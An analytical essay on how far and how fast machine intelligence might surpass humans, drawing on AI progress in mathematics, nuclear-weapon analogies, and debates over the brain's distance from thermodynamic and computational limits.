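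Machines thus went from slightly below a group of schoolchildren to level with the best Olympiad contestants in less than five years, about a tenth of the time comparable progress took in chess. But a perfect score cannot show whether the machines were better than those seven pupils or only as good. The contest also excludes adult mathematicians, whose best work goes far beyond it, although machines have begun to prove new theorems too.

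*华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (钟, 2026) describes Huawei's system as an agent optimised for competition problems, with outside tools for algebra and for drawing figures, and distinguishes it from a general-purpose model. The 2021 system also had special training, but for much easier problems. So part of the gain may resemble the difference between a pupil who has trained for the Olympiad and one who hasn't. A commenter on Grace's 2015 essay proposed a cleaner test, in which researchers would hold the task-specific training fixed, improve only the general training, and see how quickly the models pass from weak to strong human scores.

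The starting date is also open to dispute. AI Impacts counts from the first program of any kind at beginner level, and in 1964 Daniel Bobrow's program STUDENT was solving some school algebra problems stated in simple English. Counting from STUDENT includes the whole history of the field, and on that count crossing the human range took about sixty years, longer than in chess. Once researchers had found a single method, language models, it took about five years from the first models that could do such problems at all well.

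### What each view predicts

If the range of human ability is narrow, machines should take a long time to match weak performers and then a short time to match the best. Language models' progress in mathematics fits this pattern well, as does progress in Go at the professional level and in image recognition, where the passage took three years. If the range is wide, machines should spend much of their history between the weakest and the best people, as they did in chess, draughts and StarCraft, and in Go if one counts from beginners.

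But a crossing time depends on both how far the machines had to go and how fast they were improving. Developers put far more money and hardware into language models than anyone put into chess. If computing power for chess doubled every 18 months, it doubled about 33 times in the 49 years. If computing power for AI tripled every year, as the world's stock of it did in 2025, it doubled seven or eight times in the nearly five years in mathematics. The crossing in mathematics took about a quarter as many doublings as the one in chess, but only a tenth as many years. So the range in mathematics looks narrower partly because the machines were improving faster. The remaining fourfold difference could come from better algorithms or from a narrower range, and these records aren't enough to separate the two.

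People who expect AI to keep improving at its recent pace can therefore accept much of the evidence for a wide range and still expect machines to cross it quickly. Bostrom's "few moments" is still an exaggeration even for mathematics, where machines took a year to go from a gold medal to a perfect score. Grace also points out that machines cross the range at different times for different skills. If a machine takes five years to go from weak to outstanding in each skill, but starts on some skills ten years after the others, it will take fifteen years to surpass people in all of them.

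## The comparison with thermonuclear explosions

Once machines surpass the best humans at a skill, they may keep improving, as chess programs did, or may soon reach a limit. People who expect a lot of room above the human level often argue from physical abilities, where human bodies fall far short of what is possible. The most dramatic example is the thermonuclear bomb, which gets much of its energy by fusing hydrogen nuclei and releases energy at a rate that no amount of muscle could match.

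Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. In strength, speed and energy release, human bodies fall far short of what physics allows.
2. Human brains come from the same process as human bodies. Evolution built both to be good enough for survival and reproduction.
3. A limit on intelligence just above the human level would therefore be a coincidence.
4. We shouldn't believe in such a coincidence unless someone can explain it.
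5. So, without an explanation, we should expect the limit to be well above the human level.

It is unclear who first made the argument, and popular versions use bulldozers or aeroplanes as often as bombs. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, an online essay from 2011, calls the human level "not a natural plateau" and attributes it to accidents of evolution. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues directly from the laws of physics, which it says permit minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than ours.

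The programmer Maciej Cegłowski, in Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), mocks fears of runaway AI but grants that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. He suggests that someone who saw a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought nothing could go faster, yet a motorcycle does. Evolution could produce motorcycles only by first producing people who could build them.

The figures for speed and strength support the first step. The fastest sprinters reach about 12 metres per second and a cheetah about 30. The fastest car has reached 341, NASA's Parker Solar Probe has flown past the Sun at about 190,000, and light travels at 300 million. The strongest people can lift about half a tonne off the floor, while a crane in a Chinese shipyard has lifted 20,000 tonnes.

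### Energy and power

In 1961 the Soviet Union tested the Tsar Bomba, a 50-megaton hydrogen bomb and the largest nuclear weapon anyone has set off, according to Olson (2026), in *The rise and fall of nuclear weapons testing*. A megaton is the energy of a million tons of the explosive TNT, or about 4.2 × 10¹⁵ joules, so the bomb released

50 × 4.2 × 10¹⁵ = 2.1 × 10¹⁷ joules.

A resting person uses about 100 watts, or 100 joules per second. At that rate, the bomb's energy would last one person about 66 million years. But there are 8.2 billion of us, and together we use 8.2 × 10¹¹ watts at rest, so for all of humanity it would last

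2.1 × 10¹⁷ / (8.2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 256,000 seconds,

or three days. The world economy uses energy much faster, at around 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year, and would get through the same amount in about three hours.

Humanity at rest releases as much energy as the Tsar Bomba, the largest explosion people have ever caused, about every three days. The bomb's power, the rate at which it released that energy, was far greater than humanity's. Its nuclear reactions were over in well under a microsecond. Even if they had taken a whole microsecond, the power would have been 2.1 × 10²³ watts, about 250 billion times that of humanity at rest.

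Ordinary explosives are also powerful because they release energy quickly. A kilogram of body fat holds about 38 million joules, nine times as much as a kilogram of TNT. A resting body takes more than four days to burn that fat, because the lungs and blood have to deliver the oxygen. TNT needs no outside oxygen, and a detonation passes through a kilogram of it in about 12 microseconds, releasing energy at roughly 340 gigawatts, twice the combined power of all human brains.

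A nuclear weapon also leads in energy per kilogram. The Tsar Bomba weighed 27 tons, and Jed, a contributor to an online mailing list, calculated that the same yield in TNT would weigh 1.9 million times as much. Jed added that the comparison is somewhat skewed, since petrol and coal also hold more energy per kilogram than TNT. Compared with body fat, the bomb's advantage falls to a factor of about 200,000.

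| What is compared | People | Tsar Bomba | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, against all people resting for a day | 7.1 × 10¹⁶ J | 2.1 × 10¹⁷ J | 3 |
| Energy per kilogram, against body fat | 3.8 × 10⁷ J | 7.8 × 10¹² J | 200,000 |
| Power, against all people at rest | 8.2 × 10¹¹ W | 2.1 × 10²³ W | 250 billion |

So the size of the gap depends almost entirely on which quantity we compare, and none of these ratios is a forecast of how far machines could outthink people. The first step of the argument requires only one quantity in which bodies fall far short, such as power.

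The comparison also leaves out tools. People designed the bomb, so in another sense its yield is a human achievement. Yudkowsky has made that point by observing that soft animals with no claws, armour or venom caused nuclear explosions by thinking. If tools count on the human side, a fair contest in intelligence would set a machine against people with computers and libraries, who are harder to beat than people working from memory.

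### The principle of mediocrity

The claim that a limit just above human intelligence would be a coincidence relies on what astronomers call the principle of mediocrity, the assumption that what we observe is typical unless evidence suggests otherwise. For example, Earth turned out not to be the centre of the universe, and the Sun to be one star among many.

Yudkowsky applied the principle of mediocrity to intelligence when answering a reader's objections. He conceded that without a specific theory of how minds work, nobody can disprove a "magical upper bound" that happens to lie exactly above human intelligence. But he thought the principle weighed heavily against assuming one. He added that evolution does not build optimal systems, and that it got from chimpanzees to humans, without apparent difficulty, by tripling the size of the brain and enlarging the prefrontal cortex sixfold. *The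 Power of Intelligence* more mildly calls it "a bit suspicious" to assume that humans are close to the limit.

How suspicious a limit just above the human level would be depends on how high one thought the limit could be. Suppose it could lie anywhere from the human level to a million times higher, with each doubling equally likely to contain it. A million is about 20 doublings, so the chance that the limit lies within the first is 5%. If the limit could be at most ten times the human level, there are only 3.3 doublings, and the chance rises to 30%. Cegłowski thinks the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as people or sixty thousand times as smart, and that we don't know how to find out which. Neither figure has a settled meaning unless the scale of intelligence has a zero point. The principle gives a reason to doubt that the limit is just above the human level, but no good way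 to estimate the probability.

Humans are the most intelligent known animals, but ranking first after a long competition does not show that we are near the maximum. Cheetahs are the fastest runners, and machines are still much faster. The cheetah is a better comparison than human running or lifting, because humans are slower than cheetahs and weaker than elephants, so nobody would mistake our speed or strength for the limit.

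Evolution does sometimes reach a physical limit, though. The rod cells in the human eye can respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light, so engineers can't build a light detector thousands of times more sensitive, even though machines far exceed us at running and lifting. Telescopes can still detect far fainter objects than we can, because they collect more photons. A mirror 10 metres across gathers about two million times as much light as a pupil 7 millimetres across. A part of an organ can be as good as physics allows while the whole organ remains far from the limit because it is small.

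### An expert in explosives

William Leahy, the most senior US military officer at the end of the Second World War, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would "never go off". Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy and knew the navy's weapons well. The Hiroshima bomb worked by bringing together two inert lumps of metal, each small enough for one person to carry, and nothing in the history of explosives suggested that this would destroy a city.

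Grace (2015) reports in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that, as of 1940, nobody had ever made an explosive twice as effective as TNT by weight. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective, and by 1960 it was 5 million times. Anyone who had inferred a natural limit from the centuries of chemistry before 1940 would have put it at about twice the effectiveness of TNT.

Leahy's mistake is enough to answer the argument that no mind smarter than a human can exist because nobody has ever seen one. The minds we have seen are only those evolution has produced on one planet, just as the explosives Leahy knew were only those chemists had tried.

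But the people who proved Leahy wrong had quantitative reasons to doubt him. Splitting a uranium nucleus releases about 200 million electronvolts, while a typical chemical reaction releases a few electronvolts per molecule. From those figures, physicists could calculate that uranium held tens of millions of times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, though they still had to work out whether a chain reaction would release it fast enough. AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* says that such weapons were considered plausible by about 1939, six years before the first test. It suggests that the United States may have spent so heavily because the jump was foreseeable.

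Physicists could also calculate what would not happen. Before the first test, somebody asked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire by making nitrogen nuclei fuse. Cegłowski recounts that the physicists at Los Alamos worked through the reaction and found a satisfactory margin of safety. They could trust the answer because they understood the laws involved fairly well.

The same physics limits how much energy a bomb can release. By Einstein's formula E = mc², the maximum is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules per kilogram of the bomb's mass, so we can calculate how far any bomb falls short of it. The Tsar Bomba, the largest bomb ever detonated, turned about 2.3 of its 27,000 kilograms into energy. It released about 7.8 × 10¹² joules per kilogram, roughly one part in 12,000 of the maximum.

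Nobody can calculate how far intelligence could exceed that of a human mind. Physics limits how many operations a computer of a given size and power can perform, but no known law relates the number of operations to intelligence. A person who expects minds far beyond ours is like someone in 1900 who suspected that explosives could be much stronger. That person would have been right, but could not have known it or said how much stronger.

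### A seven-thousand-year jump

People also often cite nuclear weapons as an example of sudden progress. But how quickly machines improve is a separate question from how far they can surpass human intelligence, since they could have enormous room to improve beyond our level and still do so slowly.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014) measured how sudden the jump was using the relative effectiveness factor, the mass of TNT needed to match one kilogram of an explosive. AI Impacts fitted an exponential trend from gunpowder to the strongest chemical explosive before 1945 and found that the trend would have taken about 7,000 years to reach Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. This implies that explosive power per kilogram had been doubling only about once every 600 years. With a straight-line trend, or without the early gunpowder data, the jump still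 equals more than 3,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The method slightly understates the jump because the figure for Fat Man includes the weight of the whole bomb, including the casing, while the figures for chemical explosives do not.

A lump of uranium does almost nothing until it reaches critical mass, and then a chain reaction runs faster than anyone could intervene. Yudkowsky has compared this to an AI that becomes able to improve itself, with each improvement leading to the next. Grace argues that this discontinuity is different from the one in the history of weapons. Chemical explosives also depend on chain reactions, and critical mass did not hold nuclear weapons back for long, because nobody knew that concentrating uranium mattered until the discovery of fission in 1938. Even if weapons had improved gradually from then until 1945, they would still have made about a thousand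 years' worth of progress every year.

Grace and AI Impacts attribute the jump to the large gap between chemical and nuclear energy, with no natural source in between that engineers could have used first. Grace sees "no obvious analog" in AI. The closest may be the switch from nerves to electronics, since electronic signals travel millions of times as fast as nerve impulses. But computers have had that advantage since ENIAC, and they still took decades to match people at most kinds of thinking.

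The jump in power per kilogram also brought no clear jump in power per dollar. By AI Impacts' estimates, in 2014 prices, an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to make, or $111,000 once the cost of the wartime programme is spread over the first nine bombs. TNT had cost about $10,400 a ton in 1920, and ammonium nitrate about $5,600 for the same energy. These figures are rough, and the conventional ones cover only the explosive. Designers made later weapons far cheaper through years of improvement after the jump. Nielsen cites a cost for the American B83 bomb that works out at about $8 per ton in 2023 prices, over a thousand times less than TNT.

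### Can intelligence be added up?

Energy suits this kind of comparison unusually well. A joule from body fat is the same as a joule from uranium, and two identical bombs release exactly twice the energy of one. Adding up a bomb's heat and blast requires no decision about how to weight them, but adding up the different abilities that make up intelligence does, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection makes clear.

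Strength may be a fairer parallel to intelligence than energy is. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), describes both strength and intelligence as bundles of abilities that tend to go together. The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother by any test, but whether he is stronger than the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger depends on the test. The strength of a person's two hands correlates at 0.76, and verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, correlate at 0.72. Alexander concludes that "intelligence" is about as useful a word as "strength". A machine could then be smarter than us in the way we are smarter than chimpanzees, without being better at everything.

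The conclusion is reasonable, but the correlations among people only weakly support it. Alexander traces these correlations to causes that people share, such as health, schooling and genes, but machines don't have to share those causes. GPT-5, for example, is strong in mathematics but can't store new memories, which would be a very strange combination in a person. If a machine's abilities can be this uneven, the argument from physics has to be made separately for each ability. It is convincing for arithmetic, where ENIAC surpassed people, but much less convincing for judging what another person needs.

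Cegłowski doubts that intelligence is a quantity anyone can maximise. He suggests, half-jokingly, that human-level intelligence might be a trade-off, and that anything much smarter might be crippled by despair or lost in contemplation. But trade-offs are common in engineering. A motorcycle can outrun a cheetah but can't climb a tree, and a crane that lifts 20,000 tonnes is slow. Such trade-offs would make it harder to build one mind that beats people at everything, but would do little to stop engineers from building many machines that are each far better than people at something.

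### Yield and blast radius

Suppose that intelligence does behave like explosive yield, and that it can rise far above the human level. The results might still rise much more slowly. The blast of a bomb spreads in all directions, so its energy fills a volume that grows with the cube of the distance. To knock down the same kind of building at twice the distance, a bomb needs about eight times the yield. In general,

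r₂ / r₁ ≈ (E₂ / E₁)^(1/3),

where r is the radius at which the blast has a given strength and E is the yield. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons, so the Tsar Bomba was about 3,300 times as powerful. The cube root of 3,300 is about 15. The Hiroshima bomb destroyed nearly everything within about 1.6 kilometres, and the Tsar Bomba would have done similar damage out to about 24.

The area of destruction grows with the square of the radius, so it would have been about 220 times as large. With the same total yield, 3,300 Hiroshima bombs spaced so that their circles of damage didn't overlap would cover 3,300 times the area. Heat spreads over the surface of a sphere instead of filling it, so the distance at which it causes burns grows faster than the blast radius, roughly with the square root of the yield in perfectly clear air.

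Even the cube-root rule eventually fails. The physicist Edward Teller once proposed a 10-gigaton bomb, with 200 times the yield of the Tsar Bomba but, by the rule, less than six times the blast radius. In *There is no inherent limit in the destructive power* (2018), an online discussion of the proposal, one commenter recalled reading in a book that above a certain size the radius stops growing, and any extra energy only throws a piece of the Earth's crust into space faster. The claim is second-hand, but the physics is plausible because the rule assumes that the blast has air on every side, and the atmosphere has a limited depth.

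None of this limits explosions to a human scale. Even the smallest of these bombs far exceeds anything muscles could do, and physics would permit yields much larger than 50 megatons. Larger yields still bring diminishing returns because of how blasts spread through space. Whether extra intelligence also brings diminishing returns depends on the task and can't be inferred from bomb yields.

Weapons designers have acted on the cube-root relation between yield and blast radius. AI Impacts notes that the B61-12, an American bomb with a yield of up to 50 kilotons, was planned as a replacement for one of up to 360 kilotons. The B61-12 has about a seventh of the older bomb's maximum yield but, by the cube-root rule, just over half its blast radius.

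## How close the brain is to physical limits

No known law sets a maximum for intelligence, but a brain is a physical device that uses energy, sends signals and gives off heat, and researchers can ask how much better a device could do each of those things. Hardware could keep improving long after machines match us if brains fall far short of what physics allows. But if brains are already near the limit, a machine with one brain's ability will be hard to improve without more power or space.

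### What holds brains back

A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, which limits the size of the skull. Brains also use a lot of energy. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, an adult's brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its energy at rest, and a newborn's uses 65%. Communication uses about 80% of the energy in the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

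Communication within a brain is harder in larger brains. Neurons send signals along fibres called axons, which have to be longer in a larger brain. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and speeds up the signal by only about 40%. Larger brains therefore use a larger share of their volume for wiring, and signals still take longer to cross them. Signals take over 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's.

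Our brains avoid part of this problem because primate species with bigger brains have neurons that are hardly any larger. Humans fit about 100 billion neurons into 1.4 kilograms. In rodents, bigger brains have bigger neurons, so a rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms.

Random noise limits how small neurons can be. Neurons produce electrical pulses by opening ion channels, valves in the cell's membrane that let charged atoms through. Heat can open a channel by accident, so a neuron needs many channels to send a reliable signal. A thin axon, the fibre that carries the pulses, has room for only a few. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and colleagues calculated that axons become "impossibly noisy" at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres, because one accidental opening can then set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons are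 close to that size and probably misfire about six times a second. Slightly thinner ones would misfire more than 100 times a second. Stiffer channels would open by accident less often but would take more energy to open.

Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick, in *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*, estimated what a larger brain would gain. If every axon had four times the volume, signals would travel twice as fast, but the brain would be 1.6 times as wide, so they would cross it only about 25% faster. Extra blood vessels would reduce the gain to 15%, and at eight times the volume the brain would do worse than it does now. They conclude that the human brain is at or near the limit of what neurons allow. That conclusion depends on their definition of intelligence, which is roughly how many memories a brain can compare with its surroundings in a given time, and a larger,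 slower brain might still solve harder problems.

Laughlin doubts that there is a hard limit. He and Vijay Balasubramanian, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, instead expect each addition to the brain to require more resources and help less than the one before.

All of these limits come from the parts that evolution has to work with. The biologist Heinrich Reichert told Scientific American that evolution is stuck with components half a billion years old, like someone building a battleship out of modified aeroplane parts. Engineers can start again with different parts. A computer's wires have no ion channels, and signals in them travel at about half the speed of light. Noise also makes very small transistors unreliable, but only at a much smaller size than in the brain. When the article appeared, the latest chips already had 22-nanometre transistors.

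### The cost of erasing a bit

Thermodynamics sets a limit that applies to chips as much as to neurons. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information always produces some heat. Take a memory cell that holds one bit, either 0 or 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible states become one. Entropy is k times the natural logarithm of the number of possible states, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so the cell's entropy falls by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much. At temperature T, that takes an amount of heat

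E = kT ln 2.

Body temperature is about 310 kelvins, which gives

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

for each erased bit.

Carlsmith's central estimate is that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 20 watts, it would use 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, about 7 million times the Landauer limit. In a similar comparison quoted in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Yudkowsky concluded that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. He says this is because brains have to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of nerve fibre before it can fire again.

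However, some operations erase no bits. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* gives the example of NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. You can work out the input from the output, so NOT loses no information and doesn't have to produce heat. AND gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, so AND loses information and has to produce heat.

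Other operations erase many bits. Adding two 32-bit numbers and discarding the originals erases 32 bits, according to the rule in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a post by DaemonicSigil. If each of the 10¹⁵ operations were an addition of this kind, the gap would shrink from 7 million to about 200,000. But Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle carry out any computation in reversible steps, which removes the minimum energy requirement. The 10¹⁵ figure also counts the operations of a computer doing the brain's tasks, rather than the brain's own operations.

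The limit is more useful for calculating the most computing the brain could do. Twenty watts is enough for at most 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second at body temperature, and Carlsmith used this kind of calculation to get an upper bound. The physicists he consulted thought the real figure was far lower. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert pointed out that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Jared Kaplan, then an academic physicist, compared the method to estimating the maximum number of fraudulent votes in a US election from the population of the world, but he still found the bound useful for answering people who think we have no idea how much the brain computes.

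### The case for an efficient brain

In *Brain Efficiency*, the engineer Jacob Cannell argues that comparisons with kT ln 2 set an impossible standard. A working computer has to be reliable, do something more useful than erasing bits, and move information. Cannell thinks that, once the energy for all this is included, the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best energy efficiency that a conventional computer of its size could achieve.

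Cannell first argues that a reliable switch needs much more energy than the Landauer limit, which is about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature (an electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules). A switch that uses only that much energy is useless, because heat flips it almost half the time. At 0.1 electronvolts it still fails about once in a hundred times. Errors become extremely rare at about 1 electronvolt, some 50 times the limit.

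The next cost is multiplication. In Cannell's account, a synapse multiplies an incoming signal by the strength of the connection, and it does so with amounts of electric charge instead of digits. An amount made up of N charges varies at random by about √N. To tell 256 levels apart, which is 8 bits of precision, √N has to be about 256, so N is about 65,000. Cannell uses roughly 100,000 charges, at 0.1 electronvolts each. One multiplication then costs

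100,000 × 0.1 = 10,000 electronvolts ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules.

If the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of these a second, they need between 0.16 and 1.6 watts.

Finally, Cannell treats a wire or an axon as a row of devices, each a nanometre long, that receive a bit, pass it on and erase it. Moving a bit one nanometre therefore takes at least 0.1 to 1 electronvolt. The brain has something like a million kilometres of wiring, or 10¹⁸ nanometres, carrying perhaps 10 bits a second, so wiring adds between 0.1 and 1 watt.

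Synapses and wiring together therefore need between about 0.3 and 2.6 watts, and Cannell puts the brain's actual consumption at 10 watts. By this reckoning, a million-fold improvement in energy efficiency is impossible. At 10 watts and 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second, each operation uses about 600,000 electronvolts. A millionth of that is less than 1 electronvolt, which is too little to switch even one bit reliably.

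Cannell uses this to argue against a particular forecast, in which an AI about as capable as a person redesigns itself within days and becomes vastly more capable. He does not claim that machines will never surpass people. If matching the brain already takes hardware near the end of its development, such an AI can't get a million-fold gain from better chips. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* doubted that hardware was the right focus, because the decisive step might be finding algorithms as capable as the brain's.

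### Is the limit physical or practical?

DaemonicSigil's post disputes all three energy requirements. A reliable switch does need a high energy barrier, but a suitable circuit can recover most of that energy and lose only kT ln 2. Multiplication doesn't have to represent numbers as amounts of charge. Digitally multiplying two 8-bit numbers has to erase at most 16 bits, so the minimum is about 0.3 electronvolts instead of 10,000. Wiring has no minimum energy per bit moved, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

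Cannell replied that the argument had always been about conventional computers, which lose the energy of every bit they process, and conceded that the qualifier was sometimes missing. Reversible computers, which recover that energy, are still mostly theoretical. They would be bulky or slow, and very sensitive to noise. But Michael Frank, a leading researcher in the field, estimated in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank January 22 2020* (2020) that reversible computing had received only tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for conventional computing.

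The dispute over wiring went further, because critics argued that Cannell's figure is wrong even for ordinary metal wires. In 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, and the contest drew more than 100 technical comments. One entrant took a commercial coaxial cable, 100 metres long, and fed it a 1-watt signal at 5 gigahertz. The cable turns 0.906 watts of that into heat and could carry up to 160 billion bits a second, so each bit loses

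0.906 / (1.6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁵) ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per millimetre.

Cannell's claimed minimum is about 10⁻¹⁴ joules per millimetre, more than 100 times the figure for the cable. Such a cable is nearly three centimetres thick, too thick to wire a chip or a brain. But if a limit comes from the laws of physics, one counterexample of any size refutes it.

Another winner of the contest, the physicist Steven Byrnes, explained why real chips come close to Cannell's figure anyway. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), he calculates that a wire could carry a reliable signal at about 0.7 millivolts, but that ordinary transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch. Chip designers use the higher voltage for both. The energy a wire loses grows with the square of the voltage, so the wires use about (500 / 0.7)² ≈ 500,000 times more energy than they need to. Byrnes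 describes several ways to reduce this waste, such as placing a tiny voltage converter beside each transistor. He thinks some of them are physically sound but does not expect manufacturers to adopt them soon.

Gietelink Oldenziel once gave a talk supporting Cannell's view. In the *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), he wrote that he had become much more sceptical of it and that the model of wires as rows of tiny devices was probably invalid, though he judged the contest as a layman. He still found Cannell's points about trade-offs in computer design sensible.

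In one exchange in the contest, a commenter asked how the brain could be near any limit when each signal across a synapse takes about 10,000 molecules, plus thousands of ions that the cell then has to pump back. Cannell answered that a synapse stores a number, multiplies by it and updates it, all at once, and that precision requires many charges. The commenter replied that this still didn't explain why so many were necessary. Cannell's answer explains why a synapse that works with amounts of charge needs thousands of charges. It doesn't show that a machine has to multiply that way, which it would need to show to establish a limit on machines.

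So the brain is not near a thermodynamic limit. Cannell may still be right that it is hard to beat with known kinds of computer, but that is a judgement about engineering, which engineers may prove wrong.

### Using more power

Even if nobody ever builds a computer more efficient than the brain, machines can use more power, because a data centre can draw on the grid and isn't limited to the energy a person gets from food. Another commenter in the contest imagined a machine with a person's abilities that used 1,000 times as much power as a brain, or 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $2 an hour, less than the minimum wage in most rich countries.

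Cannell answered that efficiency matters a great deal for robots, which have to carry their power supply, and that the world produces less than 5 terawatts of electricity. If all of it went to such machines, it could run

5 × 10¹² / 20,000 = 250 million

of them. That is a real constraint on how many there could be, but 250 million workers who never sleep would be a very large addition to the world's workforce. Today's chips already do better than the example, since by Carlsmith's central figure they use only about 17 times as much power as a brain.

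The same commenter pointed out that even brain tissue would do better outside a skull. Someone who could grow brains in vats could make them far larger than a person could carry, and cool them with liquid near freezing instead of warm blood. Even if a machine got no more thinking out of each joule than the brain does, it could think more by using more energy.

Cannell also expects this kind of growth. He thinks the world could power up to a trillion minds if hardware were as efficient as the brain, using about 10 watts per mind.

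### Thinking ten thousand times faster

Chips have their clearest advantage in speed. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares note that a transistor can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. They suppose that a machine needs 1,000 transistor steps, one after another, to do the work of one neural spike. Even at just one billion steps a second, it could then think

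10⁹ / (1,000 × 100) = 10,000

times as fast as a person. At that speed, a year of thought would take less than an hour.

They don't claim that 1,000 transistors can simulate a neuron. That might take a vast number of transistors working in parallel, but only the steps that must wait for one another slow the machine down. Their figure covers transmitting a spike but not computing whether to fire, although they would be surprised if that computation took well over 1,000 sequential steps. Cannell puts the maximum firing rate at 1,000 spikes a second instead of 100, which would reduce the machine's speed advantage to a factor of 1,000.

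Cannell's main objection is that large networks can't run at the speed of their transistors, because moving data takes most of the time. A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, and it has to use most of them at every step. A graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for AI, keeps these strengths in a memory separate from the circuits that do the computing. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* gives a high-end GPU's memory as about 100 billion bytes and its reading speed as about a trillion bytes a second. Reading the whole memory once therefore takes about a tenth of a second, however fast the transistors switch.

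A network as large as the brain would fill the memories of about 1,000 GPUs. Since each chip can reuse each number it fetches many times, this cluster could run about 1,000 copies of the network at once, but each copy would think no faster than a person. Cannell estimates that fetching 10¹⁵ bits over the three centimetres between memory and processor takes 3,000 joules, or 300 kilowatts at 100 steps a second. A synapse stores its number where it uses it, so the brain avoids almost all of this traffic.

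The objection is a good one against GPUs, but it has limits. Engineers can make each pass faster by spreading a network over more chips than it needs and leaving most of each chip's memory empty, until delays between the chips become the bottleneck. A network that could do the same work with a hundredth of the brain's connections would also have a hundredth as much data to fetch. In practice, on the tasks they can complete, METR found that models are typically several times faster than people, far short of 10,000 times.

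Chips that store and process numbers in the same place, as synapses do, would not have the memory problem. Cannell says such a chip could run much faster than a brain if it had enough power, and the power it needs rises in proportion to its speed. An artificial brain that used 10 watts at human speed would need 10 kilowatts to think 1,000 times as fast. By the same rule, the 10,000-fold speedup that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss would take 100 kilowatts, about as much as one modern rack of AI servers uses.

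Cannell worries that 10 kilowatts of heat would be very hard to remove from the space of a brain, but a machine can be larger than a brain. At 10,000 times human speed, a step that takes a brain 10 milliseconds would take a microsecond. A signal at half the speed of light travels 150 metres in that time, so it could cross a room-sized machine well within one step.

Cannell disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares less about physics than about existing machines. They write that the hardware of 2025 would be enough for minds overwhelmingly faster than ours. The transistors of 2025 were fast enough, but nobody had arranged them into a computer that could run a brain-sized network at that speed.

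### A computer as hot as a bomb

Physics also sets limits that hold for any computer, whatever its design. Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, calculated how fast a computer with a mass of one kilogram could possibly run. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Each logical operation involves at least one such change, so the computer can perform at most

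2E / πħ

operations a second. For the 9 × 10¹⁶ joules in a kilogram, the maximum comes to about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰. Dividing the work among many processors doesn't raise it, because each one then has less energy and runs more slowly.

To reach this speed, the computer would have to use all of its mass as energy. It would hold the energy of 21 megatons of TNT in one litre, at about a billion degrees. Lloyd compares it to a thermonuclear explosion, but it would also have to run a program. He does not guarantee that anyone will get near the limit. Real computers fall short because nearly all their energy stays locked up in matter, and because they use billions of electrons to store a bit that one particle could hold.

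The physical maximum is more than 10³⁵ times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Computers in 2000 were about 40 orders of magnitude below it. Lloyd calculated that they would close the gap in 250 years if they kept improving at the same exponential rate, but he thought it highly unlikely that they would keep up that rate.

Freitas (1984), in *Xenopsychology*, had already used a limit of this kind to rank minds. His Sentience Quotient (SQ) is

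SQ = log₁₀(I / M),

where I is the number of bits a brain processes per second and M is its mass in kilograms. Each point means ten times as much processing per kilogram. A neuron has a mass of about 10⁻¹⁰ kilograms and handles 1,000 or more bits a second, which gives people an SQ of 13.

| | SQ |
|---|---|
| One neuron with the mass of the universe that takes the age of the universe to process one bit | −70 |
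| Venus flytrap | 1 |
| Apple II home computer | 5 |
| Cray-1 supercomputer | 9 |
| Human being | 13 |
| Superconducting electronics | 23 |
| Physical maximum | 50 |

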